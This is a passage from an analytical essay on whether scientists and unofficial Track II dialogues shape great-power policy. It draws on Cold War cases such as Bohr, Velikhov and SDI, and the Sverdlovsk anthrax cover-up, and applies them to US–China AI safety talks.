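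There is little comparative evidence on whether experts change what governments know and want. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most research on the subject had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and examined single cases. Researchers who study a single case are likely to pick one in which the experts seem to have mattered, so the literature gives little idea of how often similar experts tried and failed.

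### When talk alone can help

Contact can also help without teaching governments anything new about how missiles or AI work. Suppose both states in the trust game are security-seeking and both know it. They can still end up racing, because restraint is worth the risk only if the other side is at least 50% likely to restrain too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare alone.

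The two states lack a shared expectation, and a message might supply it. If one state announces that it will restrain its AI programme and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to restrain its own. The first state then does best by keeping its word, which gives it a payoff of 3 instead of 2, so nobody has to enforce the promise.

The game theorist Robert Aumann found a flaw in this reasoning in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A nervous sender that has privately decided to race would make the same announcement, because it gets 2 instead of 1 if the other side restrains. Since a sender gains from being believed whatever it plans to do, the other side can't infer its plans from the announcement. The economist Joseph Farrell was more hopeful. He and Aumann disagree about whether the sender expects the other side to believe it. A sender that does has no reason to keep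 planning to race, because restraint has become the better choice.

Aumann's objection also depends on the payoffs. If a racing state got a payoff of 1 whatever its rival did, it would gain nothing from a false announcement. A government might be in roughly that position if it thought the main danger of racing was losing control of its own models, which the rival's restraint would not prevent. Experts who convinced a government of this would make its messages easier to believe, provided the rival knew they had succeeded.

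*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested the effect of messages in a game of this easier sort. Players played with a series of anonymous partners and chose between two options. The safe option was worth 800 points whatever the partner did, while the risky one was worth 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Points raised a player's chance of winning a small cash prize. The risky option made sense only for a player who was at least 80% sure that the partner would choose it too.

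| Messages before play | Pairs in which both took the risk, later rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One player announces an intention | 53% |
| Both players announce an intention | 91% |

The announcements were not binding. With one-way messages, nearly a third of pairs ended with one player taking the risk alone, the outcome a cautious government fears most. Two-way messages mostly prevented this. An assurance from only one side, whether American or Chinese, may therefore do much less good than an exchange of assurances.

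In that experiment, playing safe paid the same whatever the partner did, so nobody had Aumann's motive to mislead. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared this kind of game with one in which a cautious player gained if the partner took the risk. Messages were less effective in the second game, as Aumann had argued. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got a more encouraging result from a game in which the sender also had that motive. One-way messages usually led to the better outcome when the sender wrote the message before choosing what to do, but worked much less well when the sender had already chosen. Perhaps people who say they will cooperate then feel some pull to do it, while people who have already chosen are only trying to influence their partner.

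These players were individuals who risked small sums and decided alone. In a government, the official who gives an assurance is often not the person who decides, so that official's reluctance to break their word may not affect the decision. The players could also see the whole payoff table and knew that their partners preferred the better outcome too. American and Chinese leaders don't know this about each other. The experiments suggest that talk can help rivals who already know from other evidence that neither wants to exploit the other.

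### Visibility in place of trust

Several people who now argue for American–Chinese exchanges on AI ask for something less than trust. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer because it judges this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. Exchanges would spread methods of testing for dangerous capabilities and let each side see some of the other's precautions. Leaders who cannot see them, he argues, will assume that their rival has given up on safety to go faster.

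Sheehan argues that one can learn from people one doesn't trust because understanding is hard to fake. Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' word that they take a risk "very seriously", but over a long conversation they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. This avoids part of the cheap-talk problem, because an official who has never dealt with a test for loss of control will struggle with detailed questions about one. Sheehan accepts that a government can understand a danger very well and race anyway, and treats what Americans learn as data for predicting Chinese behaviour, to be used alongside an analysis of Chinese interests.

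He would also share some safety techniques with a rival. Because some tests for a dangerous capability come close to instructions for building it, he would favour techniques that add far more safety than power. He thinks a measure that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. He would not trade access to chips for Chinese safety work, because he thinks a government that did such work only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. Like Haas, he expects lasting restraint to come from what a government believes about its own interests.

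Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has made a similar case from the Chinese side. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and proposes exchanges about accidents and system failures to make miscalculation less likely. Xiao also points to an obstacle that American proposals tend to overlook. Western security thinking often treats trust as something that rules and transparency build over time, while Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats it as a precondition for cooperation. Beijing may therefore see transparency as a risk to take only once trust exists. Xiao thinks AI is weakening this reluctance, because an accident in one country could harm the other whether or not they trust each other.

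The unofficial talks have continued despite the distrust. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts in Track II dialogues have discussed loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and have worked on what each side means by its terms. Xiao, who took part, writes that many on both sides have similar worries and that the talks have reduced misunderstanding among participants. The article names no government decision that changed as a result.

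Xiao's later article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), describes the obstacle as an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments make policy and manage crises. The article recommends regular channels between these experts and governments, a joint technical working group, and emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. These would give experts something like the foothold in the bureaucracy that Haas described. Xiao adds that researchers need to be able to take part without fearing that it will restrict their later travel or harm their employers.

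Some American supporters of talks want visibility to gain an advantage over China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, as saying that dialogue is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going". Chu also warned that a country that cuts itself off can no longer understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument can persuade officials in Washington who have no interest in goodwill, but it also gives Chinese experts a reason to say less when they meet Americans.

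## When experts gain access to decision-makers

Even an expert who reaches a leader in time may change nothing. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met privately with both Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt, but neither acted on his advice. Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark the year before and joined the British scientists working on the atomic bomb. He expected an arms race after the war unless Britain and the United States told the Soviet Union about the bomb, though not how to build it, and opened talks on controlling it. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he suggested that friendships between scientists of different countries might provide a first, unofficial contact.

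Bohr's friends in government got him about half an hour with Churchill on 16 May. Churchill spent much of it arguing with his own science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr never properly explained his proposal. Roosevelt, whom Bohr reached through the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, was much friendlier. They talked for more than an hour on 26 August, and Bohr left believing the president favoured an approach to Moscow. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret memorandum that rejected the idea and called for inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

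Bohr's foreign friendships had counted against him. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had invited him by letter to settle in the Soviet Union. Bohr showed the letter to British officials, but it still fed Churchill's suspicions. Roosevelt may also have been humouring Bohr in August. Either way, Bohr could not see the president whenever he needed to, as Churchill could.

### The paradox of state strength

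Bohr dealt with two democracies, though wartime secrecy had closed off most of the usual ways to reach their governments. In peacetime, an expert in a democracy can approach legislators, officials, newspapers and party leaders. Scholars who first studied cross-border networks in the 1970s therefore expected these networks to have the least influence in secretive dictatorships, and least of all on security policy, as Evangelista recalls in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995).

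Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) makes the opposite case for the Soviet Union. A centralised state offers outsiders very few routes to decision-makers, but someone who reaches the leader can change policy quickly, because the leader's decision binds everyone below. An open state offers many routes, but each leads to somebody with only a share of the authority, and opponents of the policy can use them too.

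Suppose a Soviet physicist has a 5% chance of reaching the general secretary, who has a 60% chance of adopting the advice if he hears it. An American physicist has a 60% chance of reaching a senator, who has only a 5% chance of changing the policy. Each physicist then has a 3% chance of changing policy. Evangelista's argument therefore implies that the few experts who get access do much better in closed states, not that experts in general do better there. It also implies that the Soviet Union was not as hard a test as scholars of the 1970s would have thought, so success in Moscow is weak evidence that similar experts would succeed in Washington.

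Evangelista concludes in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that outside networks were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He interviewed Soviet and American scientists and a former first deputy foreign minister, and read memoirs and the files of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The files show how limited access was; in February 1960, for example, the party's Secretariat considered whether Soviet scientists could attend a Pugwash meeting on nuclear tests. The book covers the period from Nikita Khrushchev to Boris Yeltsin. It includes issues on which scientists did and did not have foreign contacts, favourable and unfavourable moments, and policies that did and did not become more moderate. This is a much stronger design than a study of one success. Its main weakness is that scientists have reason to exaggerate their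 own part in history, though Evangelista also used the memoirs of officials who had resisted them.

Thomas Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017) reprints a comparison he wrote in 1994 under the name Risse-Kappen. He traced the idea of "common security", which holds that neither side in a nuclear rivalry can be safe unless the other feels safe too. West European Social Democrats and peace researchers developed the idea, and a commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme published it in 1982. The commission's Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov of Moscow's Institute of the USA and Canada.

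| Country | How easily the idea's supporters got in | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | With great difficulty, and only at the top | The leader adopted it within four years of the Palme report |
| West Germany | Less easily than in the United States, mainly through parties | It became common ground between the main parties after about ten years |
| United States | Easily | It remained a minority view |

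American experts, together with Senator Sam Nunn and the European allies, helped to save the ABM Treaty when Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defence threatened it. In 1986 they also persuaded the House of Representatives to back a one-year halt to nuclear tests, but the administration and its allies in Congress defeated the measure. Experts in an open political system may find it easier to keep an existing restraint than to win a new one, because stopping a change takes fewer allies than making one.

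Risse attributes the pattern to political institutions and political culture. Germans, for example, were used to bargaining between opponents at home, so a partnership with a rival made sense to them. That is plausible, but the three countries differed in many other ways. West Germany lay on the front line of any European war, which could by itself explain why Germans liked the idea more than Americans did.

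### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon known as Star Wars, a programme to research defences against Soviet missiles, possibly including weapons in space. Soviet leaders could build their own version or look for cheaper ways to defeat the American one.

The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists that year. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today, his deputies included Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Space Research Institute, Andrei Kokoshin of the USA and Canada institute, and Sergei Kapitsa, whose father had sent Bohr the unlucky invitation. The American physicist Frank von Hippel reported in Physics Today in 1989 that Velikhov wanted to reopen the exchange that had preceded the ABM Treaty with the roles reversed,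 so that Soviet scientists would now warn Americans against missile defences. His committee talked to Americans of every opinion on SDI, even the hydrogen bomb advocate Edward Teller.

The committee argued at home that the Soviet Union didn't need its own Star Wars. It could confuse a defence with decoys, overwhelm it with extra warheads or attack its satellites, all for less than the defence would cost. In December 1985 Velikhov told reporters that the Soviet responses would be twice as "cost-effective" as SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. If he was right, Moscow could cancel out a $100 billion defence for about $50 billion.

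By then the scientists had unusually good access to Soviet leaders. Sagdeev recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, brought Velikhov into working groups that advised the Politburo. Sagdeev and his colleagues also advised Mikhail Gorbachev before he became leader in March 1985, according to von Hippel (2013). The weapons industry had plans for a huge programme to compete with SDI. Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009) summarises the journalist David Hoffman's account, in which Velikhov urged Gorbachev in 1985 to reject these plans and give an "asymmetrical" response instead.

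The Soviet Union never built a full counterpart to SDI, but it went on developing advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons meant to defeat American defences. The advice was to compete more cheaply, which a government can do without wanting the competition to end.

The scientists' reasoning did not prevail everywhere, even after they gained access to Gorbachev. If countermeasures could beat SDI, Moscow had little reason to make other agreements depend on stopping it. Yet *The strategic offense initiative*, in Physics Today, describes how Soviet negotiators kept linking arms control to SDI even though their own scientists had quickly pointed out its weaknesses. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev let a deal on deep nuclear cuts collapse because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. He dropped the link for medium-range missiles the following February, but his government kept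 it for long-range ones until 1989. According to Marshal Sergei Akhromeev's memoir, which Evangelista cites, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze was ready to drop the remaining link in December 1987, but Akhromeev and a senior diplomat resisted. The scientists' advice took about four years to take full effect, even in a highly centralised state.

Brooks and Wohlforth stress economic decline, the main rival explanation for the change in Soviet policy. They complain that scholars have built dozens of elaborate models of how ideas changed that policy but only a few basic accounts of the economic pressures, so the experts' influence may look large because more people have studied it. Risse replies that Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced similarly gloomy economic conditions but sped up the production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

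On SDI, though, the economic explanation is hard to reject, because the experts recommended the option that also saved money. The armed forces had no obvious reason to object, and a lieutenant general from the General Staff sat beside Velikhov at the press conference in December 1985. The scientists probably made the cheaper option look safe to Gorbachev, a new leader who lacked the technical knowledge to judge it, but he might well have chosen it without them.

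The experts' influence is easier to see in the unilateral troop cuts that Gorbachev announced in December 1988. Since 1984, Kokoshin had been meeting West European researchers at Pugwash to discuss "non-offensive defence", the idea that an army should be able to repel an invasion but not mount one. Soviet officers disliked the idea, and it had no tradition in Soviet military thinking. Gorbachev began using its vocabulary in 1986 and 1987, then announced a cut of 500,000 men. The need to save money could explain the size of the cut, but not why he adopted a foreign theory about which forces neighbours find threatening.

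### Why influence fell after 1989

From 1989 the Soviet Union had contested elections, a livelier parliament and a much freer press. Scientists who favoured disarmament could travel, publish and lobby more freely than ever, but their influence declined. Evangelista sees this as the other half of the paradox. Weapons designers, military officers and regional politicians could now lobby too, and the top leaders could no longer settle policy on their own.

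American and Russian supporters of missile defence, for example, could now work together, and in January 1992 Yeltsin proposed that the two countries build a global defence drawing on SDI technology. Velikhov's committee had spent years arguing that such systems were a mistake. Russian weapons officials also pressed to resume nuclear testing. Meanwhile, the American scientists who had worked with the Soviet opponents of testing gained influence under President Bill Clinton.

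*Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?* (Lambeth, 1990), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, found that civilian experts' ties to Soviet policymakers were "largely personal rather than institutional". The leadership had shut most of them out for nearly two decades under Leonid Brezhnev and could do so again. The Defence Ministry and General Staff still worked out the operational details of policy, and there was no sign that they had let civilians take part. Lambeth warned that the experts' rise might prove a "passing anomaly" if Gorbachev fell, as he did in 1991.

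The timing fits Evangelista's theory, but much else changed at the same time. The Soviet Union broke up, Yeltsin replaced Gorbachev, and arms control mattered less once the Cold War was over. The scientists might have lost influence even if power had stayed concentrated.

Conversely, Evangelista notes that if a state becomes more centralised, outsiders who reach its leader should gain influence, provided that other conditions are just as favourable. This is relevant to China, where Xi Jinping has centralised more authority under himself than any leader since Mao Zedong.

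### Testing the conditions for being heard

The political scientist Jeff Checkel, who studied the Soviet foreign policy institutes, stressed timing. He argued that many of Gorbachev's ideas existed in early form in the 1960s, but Soviet institutions kept them from the leadership. In the 1980s a deeper foreign policy crisis created what Checkel called a policy window, and "policy entrepreneurs" with close ties to top leaders used it to advance the ideas.

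A window is much easier to identify after a policy has changed than before. For instance, it isn't clear that Soviet foreign policy was in deeper crisis in 1985 than in 1968. The idea is more useful when a visible event, such as a new leader taking office, marks the opening.

Four conditions recur in accounts of successful experts. The leader was looking for alternatives, someone connected the expert to the leader, a proposal was ready, and the bureaucracy that would normally have opposed it was weak. The table compares the cases, though some entries are judgements that historians could dispute.

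| Case | Leader wanted alternatives | Personal tie | Proposal ready | Rival bureaucracy weak | Policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr and Churchill, 1944 | No | Through intermediaries | In outline | No | No |
| Bohr and Roosevelt, 1944 | Unclear | Through a friend | In outline | No | No |
| Arbatov and Brezhnev, 1982 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Velikhov and Gorbachev, 1985–86 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Partly |
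| Kokoshin and Gorbachev, 1988 | Yes | Through advisers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lists like this usually come from studying successes. Suppose that 100 experts know a leader personally and five of them change a policy. A historian who studies only those five will find a personal tie every time, even though the other 95 experts had the same tie and didn't change a policy.

Personal ties explain experts' influence much less well once failures are included. Arbatov advised Brezhnev and helped to write his speeches, but the Palme report had no visible effect on Soviet policy while Brezhnev lived. Velikhov already had a place in high-level working groups under Andropov and Chernenko. In August 1983 Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, a subject on which Velikhov had been active, but he made no broader change. In a closed state a personal tie may be necessary,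 because there is no other way in, but it is not enough. Scientific reputation isn't enough either. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces*, credits the experts' credibility with getting them a hearing, but Bohr failed despite being one of the most admired physicists alive.

Experts had ready proposals in the failed cases too. Historians rarely write about experts who had nothing to propose, so it is hard to tell how much a ready proposal helps. It probably affects how quickly experts succeed more than whether they do. Gorbachev could adopt a worked-out security policy within a year of taking office partly because other people had spent years writing it.

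The evidence is mixed on whether experts need the bureaucracy opposing them to be weak. Gorbachev dismissed his defence minister in 1987, after a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and by 1988 he had much more control over the armed forces. The troop cuts followed, against the wishes of many officers. But he had already rejected a Soviet version of SDI while the military was still strong. Experts may need a weakened opponent only when their advice would take something away from that opponent.

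Among the conditions that might give experts influence, the leader's own search for alternatives has the strongest support. Much the same Soviet institutes, with much the same foreign contacts, had little influence on Brezhnev and a great deal on Gorbachev. This explanation can be circular, because scholars tend to infer what leaders wanted from what they later did. Risse has some independent evidence of what Gorbachev wanted. Gorbachev took office with clear plans for domestic reform but no firm convictions on foreign policy, so he had both a motive to ease the rivalry and room to be persuaded about how. If this condition matters most, experts have little control over whether leaders listen to them. They can mainly try to be within reach, with useful ideas, when a leader starts looking.

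### Who reaches leaders on AI

Some Chinese scientists do gain access to senior leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI at one of its regular study sessions. Xi called there for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. But officials plan such sessions carefully, so the session may reflect what Xi had already decided to emphasise.

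Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, resembles Velikhov more closely because he has both foreign contacts and a connection to the leader. Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work, and Yao plays a leading part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together prominent Chinese and Western researchers. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval. But a letter of praise is not regular advice, and there is no public evidence that Xi has changed a decision because of Yao.

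In the United States, experts' influence depends on reaching a few people around the president, including Bessent and Michael Kratsios, whose White House science office has opposed global governance of AI. American policy on this subject is less open than Risse's description of the country suggests. Company executives have had more success than safety researchers in reaching Donald Trump. In July 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met him at the White House, and within days the chipmaker announced that Washington would let it resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Access can evidently change American policy towards China within days, though in that case it loosened trade controls rather than restraining AI development.

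Neither Washington nor Beijing looks like Moscow in 1985 when measured against the four conditions. Trump and Xi have both shown some interest in AI guardrails, so they may be open to ideas, but neither has suggested that his country's current approach is failing. Proposals are plentiful, but the agencies most likely to resist restraint, including both countries' armed forces, are not noticeably weak.

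### What people in the talks report

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate, describes it in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). The dialogue has run for twelve rounds and continued through the pandemic, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Private foundations pay for it, which helps to explain why it outlasted official channels.

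Li thinks that little of this work reaches policymakers, for different reasons in each country. American participants and the analysts who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly work in separate professional circles and have different funders. For example, the dialogue produced a glossary of AI terms in both languages, but there is no procedure for bringing its definitions to the American agency that sets technical standards. Chinese researchers work closer to their government, so their advice can reach officials more directly, but this closeness also makes Americans wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal judgement or an official message.

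If Li is right, the Chinese experts best placed to influence Beijing are the ones Americans find hardest to trust, and the Americans who are freest to speak have the least influence in Washington. Li's account of these obstacles is reasonable, but it doesn't measure them, because it includes no interviews with officials about what they read or ignored. Participants describe the talks themselves more warmly. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years in one dialogue to discuss why such contact should continue despite the wider rivalry. People who have kept attending for seven years are more likely than others to think the talks worthwhile.

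In September 2026 Kimmel, a former American diplomat who did the research as a fellow at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, tried to compare the views of officials and Track II participants directly. Seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Barack Obama, Trump or Joe Biden answered a survey, as did six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

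Both groups thought cooperation on the topics valuable. They differed mainly about what could be done. The former officials put only two topics above 50% feasibility, which were nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic on nearly every topic and also thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

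- the risk that AI models help someone to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse
- dangers from non-state groups
- nuclear risk

The former officials had good reasons for their caution. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. A Track II participant who has spent years in friendly technical discussions may never have faced such a refusal to talk. But the officials' pessimism came from talks on trade, cyber theft and military incidents, and the two governments may have more of a common interest in preventing AI accidents.

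The survey is too small to show how far apart the groups are. If one of the seven officials had scored a topic 4 instead of 2, the officials' average would have risen by almost 0.3 on a scale that spans four points. Kimmel recruited the officials through professional connections and the Track II group through connections and referrals, so neither group is a random sample. All the officials were American and had left the government, so their answers cannot show what serving officials think, let alone what Beijing would accept.

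Kimmel also did not ask whether Track II advice had ever changed anyone's decision, so the result is more useful as a warning about the third condition, the ready proposal. If experts consistently overestimate what officials can negotiate, they may bring ambitious plans when a leader wants something small enough to sign. Kimmel suggests that governments invite public comments before talks and send people closer to the margins of Track II meetings, which would let experts learn what officials need.

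### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The best candidate for a Track II success on AI is the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their first joint position on limiting a military use of AI.

The timing makes it plausible that unofficial talks contributed to the outcome of the Lima meeting. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had by then been discussing AI and security for five years, and it had published its glossary eleven weeks earlier, on 30 August 2024. Diplomats negotiating a sentence about "human control" benefit if specialists on both sides have already worked out what the other side means by such terms.

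The American half of the statement, however, can be explained without Track II. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar commitments, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. According to Kimmel, the two governments behind the statement also had their own channel, a working group on nuclear command and control that they set up in 2024.

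Ideas may also have moved from government to the unofficial talks. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when it published the 2022 review. In April 2024, after leaving office, he and Hass wrote for Brookings about laying the groundwork for an AI dialogue with China. Because people like Kahl move between the two, a phrase that appears in an unofficial paper before an official one may still have started in government.

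If Track II made a difference, it was more likely on the Chinese side, because Beijing had not previously joined the American commitment. Chinese experts may have reassured officials that the wording was not a trap, but Xi may equally have agreed because the promise required little of him. A Chinese official's account of such advice, or an internal paper from before Lima that used the dialogue's language, would be good evidence of the experts' influence. Neither government credited outside experts in its public account of the meeting.

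## When sincere scientists speak for a deceptive state

The Soviet physicists who argued against missile defences gave Americans reasoning they could check for themselves, but Soviet biologists in the same years mostly gave them assurances. The biologists told American colleagues that the treaty banning biological weapons was working and that a 1979 anthrax outbreak had come from bad meat. Both claims were false, though some of the scientists who made them probably believed them.

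### The programme behind the treaty

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Britain's draft had provided for on-site inspection, but the two superpowers removed that provision. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme only months before the signing. The programme came to include 40–50 facilities, some of them run by a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

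Leitenberg lists a small group of senior scientists in the Soviet Academy of Sciences among the forces that sustained the programme. The most important was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and he wanted money for genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a memorandum that Ovchinnikov reportedly sent to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new techniques for weapons. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody there would pay for medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

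The story of the memorandum comes from a defector who heard about it from friends and never read it, and Zilinskas thinks the General Staff had the final say. But former weapons scientists agreed almost unanimously that Ovchinnikov's influence was vital. He used his access to Soviet leaders and a ready proposal to start an arms programme in a field that the United States had just left. Velikhov later used the same kind of access and preparation to argue against a Soviet Star Wars.

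The United States had added to the distrust. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological work. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent went on telling Moscow that the Americans had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the messages had not influenced the decision to break the treaty. But the Soviet scientists whom he and Zilinskas interviewed all remembered compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the Americans were still making biological weapons. Some of them may therefore have thought that they were keeping up with a rival that was also breaking the treaty.

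Moscow classified this programme more highly than its nuclear weapons. Even managers at Biopreparat did not know how leaders had made the main decisions, and a biologist outside the programme could honestly tell a foreigner that he had never heard of it.

### The tainted-meat story

In early April 1979, people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with anthrax, and at least 68 died. According to Wampler and Blanton (2001), *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, maintenance workers at a military site called Compound 19 had failed to replace a filter, and spores had escaped into the air. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. Romanenko, a local health official, later told reporters that he and his colleagues had known this was "utter nonsense" (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19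 sought*). They still spent months seizing and testing meat, while KGB agents took the medical records from his office.

By 1980 American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons plant. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long opposed biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the evidence, partly because most of it was second-hand. His doubts probably grew when another American accusation, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, proved unsubstantiated.

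In August 1986 the Soviet health ministry let Meselson question four physicians in Moscow for three days. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their detailed account. They said that a plant outside Sverdlovsk had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of animal feed made from slaughterhouse waste. Animals that ate it caught anthrax, their owners sold the meat privately, and 96 people fell ill, of whom 64 died. The physicians showed Meselson autopsy photographs and gave him original warning posters from 1979. They said that the victims' lungs were undamaged.

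Two details did not fit the story well. About 30% of the patients worked at one ceramics factory, which the doctors explained by saying that 15 carcasses had been delivered there. They also said that no two patients came from the same household, which is odd if families had been eating infected meat together. Six weeks later one of the four, Vladimir Nikiforov, told another group of Americans that perhaps ten families had more than one case. That group had not yet received Meselson's notes and recorded the remark as new information.

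### Two academies compare notes

Joshua Lederberg led the second group, which came from the US National Academy of Sciences. He was a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had advised the American government when it negotiated the convention. The delegation met Soviet scientists in Moscow on 8 and 9 October 1986 at Ovchinnikov's own institute, though he was abroad. Zilinskas quotes a later director of the institute as saying that secret decrees had made it one of five Soviet Academy institutes with a leading part in "biosecurity" work. According to ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*, a Wall Street Journal series had alleged before the visit that Ovchinnikov directed three laboratories for military genetics.

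The U.S. National Academy of Sciences (1986) recorded that the atmosphere was very good. The two delegations quickly agreed that biological weapons had no rational military use for a superpower. A Soviet political scientist said he did not think anyone was violating the convention. Several Soviet biologists invited the Americans to visit their laboratories and question the staff.

Evgeny Sverdlov, who chaired the Soviet side, explained how friendship between scientists could help. If he were in frequent contact with Alexander Rich, an American biologist in the room, he could discount an accusation that Rich was developing biological weapons. By the same reasoning, an American who knew Sverdlov well would have discounted charges against the institute where they were meeting.

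Most of the Soviet delegates may have been sincere. Some said privately that they had learned about the Sverdlovsk outbreak only while preparing for the meeting. In a memo dated 12 October, Lederberg (1986) reported that two officials had briefed the delegates as a group about a week earlier, and that most had very little background in the subject. The delegate from the Defence Ministry said nothing during the meeting.

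Lederberg came away with "very little doubt" that the doctors had treated an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. He thought it would be extremely imprudent for the United States to keep citing the outbreak as evidence of a violation. He was more careful about the programme itself, noting that the doctors' evidence revealed nothing about the military site and that any soldiers who fell ill would probably have gone to a different hospital. He wanted Washington to continue pressing for some form of inspection.

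Others repeated the meat story with less caution. In April 1988 Soviet health officials presented it in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, at meetings Meselson had arranged. He called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the American evidence on Soviet violations "largely discredited". The scientists had good reason to distrust the intelligence agencies after yellow rain, but the agencies were right about Sverdlovsk.

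The talks between the academies grew more ambitious. In May 1988 the Soviet delegation toured part of the US Army's main biodefence laboratory (U.S. National Academy of Sciences, 1988). By October 1989 the two sides were discussing inspections. According to the U.S. National Academy of Sciences' *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* (1989), a Soviet epidemiologist proposed that each country set up a committee, including independent scientists, whose members would hold permanent visas to inspect the other country. A Soviet colonel objected that an American draft would let a country keep 500 tons of anthrax. His government had a plant in Kazakhstan that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

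### How the truth came out

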